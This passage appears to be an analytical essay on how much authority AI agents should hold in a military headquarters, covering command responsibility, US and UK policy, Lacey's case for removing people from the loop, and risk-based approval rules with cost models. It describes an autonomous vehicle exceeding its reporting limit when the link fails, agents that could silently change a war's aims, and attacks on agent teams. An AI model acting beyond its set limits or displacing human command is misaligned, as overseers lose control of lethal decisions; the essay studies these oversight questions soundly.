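Command responsibility, a separate rule of criminal law, makes commanders liable for war crimes by their subordinates if they knew or should have known of them and didn't take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The rule applies only if a subordinate committed a crime, and software can't commit one. If an agent mistook a hospital for a barracks and a strike followed, there might be no crime for the general to answer for, although the state would still be responsible. Armed forces can reduce this gap by naming a risk owner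 for each agent, as Nichols proposes, but losing a command is a much lighter sanction than a war crimes conviction.

### Which policies reach the staff

Weapons policies apply to less of the headquarters than people might expect. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that people routinely confuse "agentic warfare" with autonomous weapons, so they can easily assume the same rules cover both.

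| Rule | What it covers | Does it reach staff work? |
|---|---|---|
| Precaution and proportionality | Attacks, with a general duty of care in all operations | Yes |
| Command responsibility | War crimes by subordinates | Only through the commander's supervision of people |
| US directive 3000.09 | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Mostly no |
| US memorandum NSPM-11 | AI across national security | Yes |
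| British policy JSP 936 | AI across defence | Yes |
| Paris declaration | AI-enabled weapons | No |

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09*, last updated in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. According to Lawfare, it sets out which systems need an extra review before development. It doesn't ban any type of weapon.

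Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets by itself. An empty headquarters that sent its orders to human pilots wouldn't meet that definition. If it sent them straight to armed drones, the headquarters and the drones together arguably would. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Bondar and Mande want the Pentagon to settle the question by including any agent whose actions can lead to a kill. Even then, the rule might not cover an agent that moved the only battery away from the port. People could die as a result, but the agent would not have selected a target.

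NSPM-11, signed in June 2026, goes further by defining the chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals" through which authority, direction and control pass. A headquarters with no people would be hard to fit into that chain unless its orders counted as those of the general above it. But the memorandum's clause on commanders' accountability concerns free speech, surveillance and civil liberties, and doesn't mention the results of a campaign. The Pentagon had 90 days to finish the new weapons directive that the memorandum ordered, but the government hadn't published it by late September, according to a Chinese news agency report (Tan, 2026, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*).

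A Pentagon official said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions", and that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for the lawful use of any AI tool. The first statement would rule out a headquarters with no people, but it is a comment to a reporter and doesn't define "critical".

British policy is the clearest obstacle to the Zero Person Headquarters. Ellis's slides call it JSP 396, apparently a slip for JSP 936, the ministry's policy on dependable AI. In his summary, AI should augment and empower people rather than replace them, and the Zero Person Headquarters replaces them. The ministry could rewrite that policy, though. The Paris declaration of 2025 is narrower. Its signatories promise not to let an autonomous weapon make life-and-death decisions "completely outside human control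 and a responsible chain of command". The promise is political, and "completely" allows a great deal of autonomy.

New international rules seem far off, even for weapons. During UN talks in September 2026, American and Russian diplomats had several safeguards deleted from a draft (Yu, 2026, *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*). Tan's report lists human review of AI-chosen targets among the deletions. In November, Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", so states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*).

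Ellis asks whether command and control should have looser limits than weapons do. It probably should for convoy schedules and shift rosters. But a headquarters also chooses what to attack and whom to leave undefended, and an error in those choices can do more damage than a faulty drone.

### Lacey's last order

Ellis suggests that people may be unnecessary in a headquarters. James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, thinks that keeping them there would cause defeat in a fast enough war. In *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), he predicts that AI will control at least the decisive opening battles of wars after 2030, and that any country keeping people in or on the loop will lose. He assumes that AI will by then perform every cognitive task as well as people do, or at least every task that fighting requires. Ben Zweibelson, a military theorist, raised a similar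 possibility in *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged* (2023).

In Lacey's scenario, the fighting starts in computer networks and in space within seconds, and millions of cheap drones follow. AI agents command the swarms, and higher-level agents command those agents, because a side that stops for human review loses to one that doesn't. If a swarm of 10,000 drones loses 1,000 against the first of its ten targets, a tactical agent reassigns some of the rest. If losses in the Taiwan Strait are very heavy, operational agents may bring in forces from other regions, or give up the strait and attack elsewhere.

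People would therefore have to make their decisions before the war, in a statement of commander's intent that Lacey expects to run to tens of thousands of pages. Officers and AI would write it together, test it in thousands of simulations and keep it up to date in peacetime. Once the war began, people would give the system no further orders. The statement would also have to include any moral limits, because the agents would have none of their own.

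Lacey would also have people decide whether to start a war, because false alarms have brought the world close to nuclear war before. He thinks staff officers would need to understand war better than any staff before them. This fits poorly with an empty headquarters, where they would get little practice.

Lacey's argument from speed is strongest for defending computer networks. At the operational level, physical distance leaves more time. A drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour needs more than 40 minutes to cross the Taiwan Strait at its narrowest point, and ships need hours, so a person could take ten minutes to decide whether to abandon the strait. Lacey could answer that by then agents would have made thousands of smaller choices, which might already have settled the matter.

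He also expects the agents to reprogram themselves during the fighting and to become perhaps ten times better by the end of the first day, which would make any earlier test of how they interpreted the commander's intent out of date. Zweibelson (2026) argues in *Strong Artificial Intelligence* that nobody can contain or manage such AI with conventional military frameworks, and commander's intent is one of those frameworks. Lacey assumes that the systems stay aligned with what people want, and a longer document would be little help if they didn't.

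The commander's intent also serves as a standard for judging mistakes. According to FAS, the 2012 version of the American directive counted civilian damage as unintended if it went beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allowed. An investigator would struggle to apply that standard if the statement of intent were too long for anyone to read.

### Why intent can't be settled once

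The strongest argument against Lacey is that governments change their aims during a war, often because of what the war has taught them. Lacey quotes a historian of the Korean War to show that armies will still need ground troops, and the same war is an example of changing aims. In June 1950 the United States and its allies set out to repel North Korea's invasion. After their success at Inchon in September, they decided to unify the country. China then intervened in force, and by the spring of 1951 Washington was willing to settle for a line near the old border.

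A long enough statement of intent could have included a branch for Chinese intervention. It could hardly have specified how much unification would be worth after months of casualties, or how long the allies would keep fighting for it. The leaders hadn't decided these things in June 1950, so an agent that had to infer the new aim from the old document would have been making policy. The leaders settled these questions in response to events, and they disagreed. General MacArthur, who commanded the UN forces, publicly opposed the more limited aim, and President Truman dismissed him in April 1951.

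An officer given freedom under mission command can report that the mission no longer makes sense and ask for a new one. Lacey's agents, who may seem to have the same freedom, report only to other agents, and no person is due to give them another order.

Lacey has a reasonable reply for a very short war. If the opening battles last a few hours, the government's aims may not have time to change, and he expects people to take a larger part afterwards. But his own example is difficult even in a short war, because if the country went to war to protect Taiwan, agents that abandoned the strait would have changed the aim of the war, even if the written intent allowed it.

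An operational headquarters usually runs a campaign for months, so its aims have much more time to change. Suppose the standing guidance makes defending the port the top priority because reinforcements are due to land there, and the government then decides to seek a ceasefire and keep the reinforcements at home. The missile threat, the shipping schedule and the state of the cranes would not have changed, so agents would go on defending the port until a person told them the priority had changed.

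## Three rules for dividing decisions by risk

A person must be able to change a headquarters' priorities during a campaign, but most of its decisions don't change those priorities and may not need a person's approval. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says people cannot approve each step once agents carry out long chains of actions. It recommends deciding which actions need approval by their risk, sensitivity and reversibility. Three military proposals from 2026 offer more specific rules.

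The three rules differ mainly in when people exercise control. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes prior control, which people exercise before a problem arises, from real-time control. With prior control, people have more time to think but know less about the situation. With real-time control, they can have the facts but may not have time to use them.

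### Meaningful Human Command

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) rely mostly on prior control. They take the older idea of "meaningful human control" to mean that an operator directly oversees a system and can intervene. They argue that this leads to micromanagement and fails when the enemy jams the link. They would instead apply mission command to machines. The commander decides how much risk is acceptable and lists the events the machine must report. The machine decides the rest and may divide the task among other machines.

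In their fictional example, an unconscious soldier needs surgery, but enemy air defences keep rescue aircraft away, so the commander turns to an uncrewed ground vehicle. It offers a fast route over open ground, a partly covered route under trees, and a slow, well-hidden route over steep terrain. The commander chooses the partly covered route and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. The vehicle must report at once if its exposure to detection rises above normal limits. It must also notify the commander, with a recommendation, if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time.

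The vehicle soon slows down to raise less dust. This adds 2% to 3%, which is within its limit. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour adds 7%. The vehicle messages the commander, but the message doesn't get through, so the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander finds out partway through the detour and approves it.

Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that the vehicle exceeded its risk threshold, but treat the detour as good judgement in the service of the mission. For this soldier they are probably right. On a 40-minute journey, 7% is less than three minutes, and waiting for a reply could take longer. But the limit stopped constraining the vehicle as soon as the link failed, and an approval that arrives during the detour comes too late to prevent it. A commander who sets a limit also needs to specify what the machine should do if it reaches that limit and nobody answers.

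*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes a stricter arrangement called a delegation envelope. An agent acts freely inside the envelope, asks at its boundary, and escalates or abstains outside it. The more serious the action, the more certain the agent must be that it is authorised. An agent that was 95% sure might redirect a drone but not move a missile battery. In the evacuation, this rule could have left the vehicle waiting at the fallen tree with a casualty aboard, so stopping isn't always the safe default either.

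The evacuation is an unusually easy case for this approach, which Hepworth and colleagues think could cover all military uses of AI. The vehicle has one task, anyone can measure its journey time, and it was certified for such missions months earlier. A headquarters pursues several aims at once, and an agent there often decides whether to report based on its own estimate. Suppose a commander tells an agent to report when the chance of an attack on the airfield passes 30%. If the agent wrongly puts the chance at 10%, it sends no report, and the commander has no simple measurement, such as journey time, that would reveal the mistake.

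The vignette also isn't evidence that machines can follow mission command. In 2020 R. J. Bunker answered "yes and no" to whether machines could follow a commander's intent, carry out mission orders and show initiative. Hepworth and colleagues change all three answers to yes, partly because of how the vehicle behaves in a story they wrote.

### The INSS model

In April 2026, Elise Annett and James Giordano of the Institute for National Strategic Studies (INSS), part of the US National Defense University, published a model that matches each level of autonomy to a form of human engagement.

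| Level | What the AI does | What people must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Gathers data, finds patterns, makes recommendations | Interpret and check the output |
| 2. Advisory | Ranks options and shapes courses of action | Question its assumptions and logic |
| 3. Supervisory | Carries out limited tasks and adjusts them within set bounds | Intervene at set points and hold regular reviews |
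| 4. Conditional | Chooses and acts within defined missions | Build ethical limits and accountability into the system |
| 5. High autonomy | Adapts and directs itself in complex environments | Validate it before use and set limits in doctrine |

As the level of autonomy rises, people exercise more of their control in advance rather than in real time. At the highest level, they depend on validation before deployment, but Richard and colleagues found that current tests support only narrow claims about agents. Human control is therefore least certain to work where the software has the most freedom.

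Annett and Giordano add three mechanisms: mandatory human checkpoints when a situation crosses an escalation threshold, transparent outputs, and decision logs that others can audit. They don't specify any thresholds. They would involve people more deeply when the risk is high and allow more autonomy when time is short, but this doesn't settle how to handle a decision that is both risky and urgent, such as moving the battery.

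Like the "loop" labels, the levels fit particular functions better than whole systems. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (Annett and Giordano, 2025) had already drawn this distinction. The same agent might direct a surveillance drone at level 3 but stay at level 1 when the choice is between the port and the airfield.

### The Brazilian architecture

*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) has the simplest rule, which is that any recommendation that could affect operations or weapons must pass an approval gate before it takes effect. In its design for Brazil's navy, army and air force, an orchestrator divides a request among specialised agents, each with access to only some of the data. In a joint air-defence operation, for example, the agents combine reports from several sources, recommend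 a response with supporting evidence, and wait for a person to authorise it.

Agents' permissions depend on the type of work. They have the most freedom with routine administrative data, though they may only produce reports and analyses. At the operational level, they can combine information from the whole theatre and propose courses of action, subject to the operational commander's approval. At the tactical level, they may issue alerts and suggestions, while a person directly controls any effect on weapons.

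The gate gives some protection against deception, because an enemy who deceived an agent behind it would still have to get the agent's bad recommendation past an officer. Braga and colleagues cite research in which attacks on teams of agents without adequate safeguards succeeded up to 100% of the time.

Requiring human approval adds delay. Braga and colleagues have not built a prototype, but they propose a simulated exercise that would record the time to approval and how often people override the agents.

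### The three rules applied to the battery

American doctrine already divides authority over a battery like this one. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), a non-binding advisory, the area air defence commander assigns theatre-level units such as a Patriot battery to protect sites on the joint force commander's list of defended assets. The area air defence commander can delegate engagement authority to lower levels, within limits that depend on the threat and the complexity of the fight.

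The decision to fire can therefore be made at a lower level than the decision about where the battery goes. This makes sense because a crew may have very little time to stop an incoming missile, while moving the battery makes one site safer and another less safe. Closeness to a weapon is thus a poor measure of how much authority a decision needs.

None of the three proposals discusses moving a battery from a port to an airfield, so the entries below are inferences from their general rules.

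| Decision | Meaningful Human Command | INSS model | Brazilian architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a drone to watch the enemy missile units | Agent acts within its limits | Agent acts, with regular reviews | A person approves first |
| Move the battery after the ship unloads, as standing guidance allows | Agent acts and reports | Depends on the level chosen | A person approves first |
| Move it tonight and leave the port undefended | Agent recommends and asks | A person decides, if the move crosses a threshold | A person approves first |
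| Make the same move when the commander can't be reached | Agent may act if it judges that the intent requires it | Not specified | The battery stays |
| Choose which reports the commander sees | Agent chooses, unless the commander sets limits | Officers question its assumptions | No approval, but recommendations cite their sources |

The rules differ most on what should happen when the commander is out of reach. For the battery, the Brazilian default is safer because staying put follows the commander's last known priority, and launchers on the road can defend neither site. For an incoming missile, the same default could be disastrous, and a limit agreed in advance works much better. The right default depends on whether a wrong action or a late one would do more harm.

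### When approval is worth the wait

A simple sum makes that comparison explicit. Let p<sub>agent</sub> be the chance of a serious error when the agent acts alone, and p<sub>approved</sub> the chance when an officer must approve. If L is the cost of an error and D the cost of the delay, approval is worthwhile when:

$$(p_{\text{agent}} - p_{\text{approved}}) \times L > D$$

The numbers below are purely illustrative, with costs in arbitrary points.

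| Case | Error rate, agent alone | Error rate with approval | Cost of an error | Gain from approval | Cost of delay | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest stakes | 6% | 4% | 100 | 2 | 3 | Delegate |
| High stakes | 6% | 4% | 500 | 10 | 3 | Approve |
| Less reliable agent | 15% | 4% | 100 | 11 | 3 | Approve |

With error rates of 6% and 4%, the two choices break even at an error cost of 3 ÷ 0.02 = 150. The error cost might be below that for moving the battery a few kilometres within the port, and well above it for moving the battery to the airfield. The same agent could then need approval for the move to the airfield but not for the move within the port.

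The result depends heavily on the agent's error rate, which a headquarters is unlikely to know well. At an error cost of 100, delegation is better if the rate is 6%, but approval is better if it is above 7%. If an agent fails 3 of 50 tests, its measured rate is 6%, but the 95% confidence interval extends up to about 16%. Estimating the rate to within one percentage point would take about 2,200 independent tests, all representative of the campaign.

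A commander can instead weigh the possible rates by their likelihood, rather than assume the worst. Suppose the true rate is either 6% or 15%. At an error cost of 100, the average gain from approval exceeds the cost of delay if the chance that the rate is 15% is greater than one in nine.

The last row of the table also assumes the officer performs well, because the error rate with approval stays at 4% even when the agent's own error rate rises to 15%. In the first row, the officer removes a third of the errors. If the officer removed only a third in the last row too, the rate with approval would be 10% and the gain would be 5 points instead of 11. Approval would still be the better choice, but if it had become a formality, the gain would be close to zero and the delay would remain.

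According to an instruction from AFSOC, the US Air Force's special operations command, reasonably estimating a risk and deliberately accepting it "is not gambling", but risking the force without a reasonable level of information is. By that standard, delegating a task to an agent with a well-tested 6% error rate could be a sound decision, but delegating it to an agent that nobody has tested under similar conditions would be a gamble, even if its true error rate turned out to be lower.

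### Errors that lead to other errors

The sum treats each decision as separate, but one wrong decision can cause others. If an agent wrongly records that the ammunition ship has unloaded, it may release the battery, cancel the port's fighter cover and send the unloading crews elsewhere.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes a model of this problem. Let a be the share of actions that an agent takes without review, c the cost of reviewing one action, h the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β how strongly errors spread. The average cost per action is:

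$$T(a) = c(1-a) + ha(1+\beta a)$$

If errors don't spread (β = 0), the best policy is to review every action when the harm h is greater than the review cost c, and none when it is smaller. If errors do spread, reviewing only some actions can be best even when h is less than c. In the published example, the best share to review is about a fifth when h is about a third of c, and 92% when h is four-fifths of c. The model assumes that review removes all the harm, so it overstates how effective reviewers are.

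The need for supervision can also change from hour to hour. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's recent incidents helped predict later ones in logs of coding agents and in a benchmark of multi-step tasks. They then trained a policy in a simulation to decide when a person should take over. A person was in control 0.9% of the time when the link between errors was half its normal strength, 46.4% at normal strength, and 73.6% at one and a half times normal strength.

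Those percentages depend on the simulation's assumed costs and shouldn't guide a real staff. The pattern still suggests requiring more approvals for several hours after an agent makes a serious mistake, then relaxing the requirement if no others follow. Yan and colleagues assume the supervisor notices each incident promptly, but in a campaign the staff might not discover the mistake about the ship until the port was under attack.

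### Costs that don't fit the sum

Decisions differ in how much time they leave to correct an error. A drone sent to the wrong place can turn round, but a commander can't recall a reserve battalion in the middle of a battle. Waiting keeps the choice open, a benefit that staff must remember to weigh against the drawbacks of delay.

Escalation creates another problem for this calculation. Suppose a move has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a wider war, and the staff rates the harm of that war at 1,000,000 points. The expected harm is 100 points, far more than the 3 points of harm from delay. But nobody can estimate such a small probability reliably, and if the true chance were 1 in 1,000,000, the expected harm would be only 1 point. A headquarters can decide more safely by listing the actions that might widen the war and reserving them for a person.

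Governments already reserve some decisions in this way. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes American policy that forbids agencies from using AI to remove the human in the loop from actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions on starting or ending the use of nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the rule to what the president learns before deciding.

The sum also can't establish who may accept the risk. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 4* (2026), which covers safety, requires organisations to plan for risks above the level a commander or manager may accept. If a watch officer may accept a small delay to a convoy but not the loss of the port, a favourable sum doesn't authorise the officer, or an agent acting for them, to risk the port. Saving time also doesn't remove the legal duties of those who plan attacks.

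### A simulated proportionality judgement

Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, tried to quantify one of those legal judgements. In their invented scenario, planners want to use a cyberattack to disable an enemy air-defence network in a coastal city for 60 minutes so that aircraft can get through. The city's military and civilian services share infrastructure, so the attack could also cut hospital data links and disrupt control of shipping. A human operator and an AI agent spend an hour judging whether the attack would be proportionate.

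The simulation tracks the operator's expertise and workload, the agent's competence and authority, the operator's trust in the agent, and their shared awareness of the situation. The agent's authority U changes with trust T, shared awareness S and uncertainty σ:

$$\frac{dU}{dt} = 0.45T + 0.35S - 0.25\sigma$$

At the start, T is 0.40, S is 0.25 and σ is 0.35. The terms for awareness and uncertainty cancel, so only trust raises the agent's authority. For about 26 minutes, or 44% of the hour, the two learn from each other and the proportionality score stays slightly positive. Then trust collapses, the agent rapidly loses its authority and the score turns negative. Maathuis and Cools conclude that the planners should delay, abandon or redesign the attack.

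They describe the balance as fragile under high uncertainty, but they report only one level of uncertainty, so readers can't see how much reducing it would help. The collapse also depends on the model's odd assumption that military advantage comes partly from the agent's authority. Taking authority away from the software therefore makes the attack look less valuable. In a real operation, disabling the air defences would be just as valuable if a person took over the assessment.

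No people took part, so the result can't show whether a human-AI team would judge proportionality well. It does illustrate a danger for any rule that relies on one approval. An officer who approved the attack after 20 minutes would have seen a positive score, but that approval would have been out of date by the end of the hour.

### Four hard cases

The main effort is the part of an operation that gets priority for support, and choosing it is an act of command. A commander makes this choice only a few times in a campaign, usually with hours or days to think, so even the simple sum favours leaving it to a person. Gradual change is harder to manage. An agent that may shift up to 5% of the theatre's artillery ammunition each day without asking could move half of it in ten days. Each shift would be within the limit, but together they could change the main effort without anyone deciding to. Limits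 therefore have to apply to the running total as well as to each shift.

Decisions about scarce forces are easier to delegate to an agent when it can return the forces before they are needed elsewhere. For example, it could lend a tanker aircraft to another squadron for two hours if no other task needs the aircraft before then. Committing the only reserve battalion is harder to delegate because it leaves no reserve for the next emergency. A list of defended assets can settle some conflicts over scarce forces in advance. When the list doesn't rank the competing sites, or the reason for the ranking has changed, the commander should decide after seeing which site would go without protection.

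Setting target priorities can have serious consequences, even when it looks like harmless analysis. In the Brazilian architecture, agents may help to prioritise targets using criteria the command has already defined, and the approval gate comes later, before any action against a target. But if the staff has time to examine only 20 of 200 possible targets, the ranking determines which 180 nobody considers. An officer with legal and intelligence advice should approve the ranking criteria, and the staff should regularly examine a few targets from the bottom of the list.

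The ranking can also reinforce its own mistakes. In the first part of their INSS essay, Annett and Giordano warn that a system may judge an action's effects using the same data that led to the action. Suppose an agent ranks radars by their transmissions and counts a radar as destroyed when the transmissions stop. An enemy could make a failed strike look successful by switching the radar off. The staff needs to check the result against a separate source, such as satellite images, before the agent uses it to choose the next target.

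Deciding what the commander sees is the hardest case, because the usual approval process doesn't work. An officer who read every discarded report to check the agent would be doing all the work the agent was supposed to save. Reviewing only the finished summary isn't enough either. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors from their output alone, and calls for supervision while the agent works.

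Reading a random sample of the discarded reports would reveal a filter that fails often, but could miss rare failures. If an officer reads 50 of 10,000 discarded reports and finds nothing important, the share of important reports among those discarded is probably below 6%, which could still mean up to 600 reports. If only one of the 10,000 mentioned the ammunition ship, the sample would have a 0.5% chance of including it. A conventional program should therefore forward every report that matches the commander's list of critical information requirements, however low the agent ranks it.
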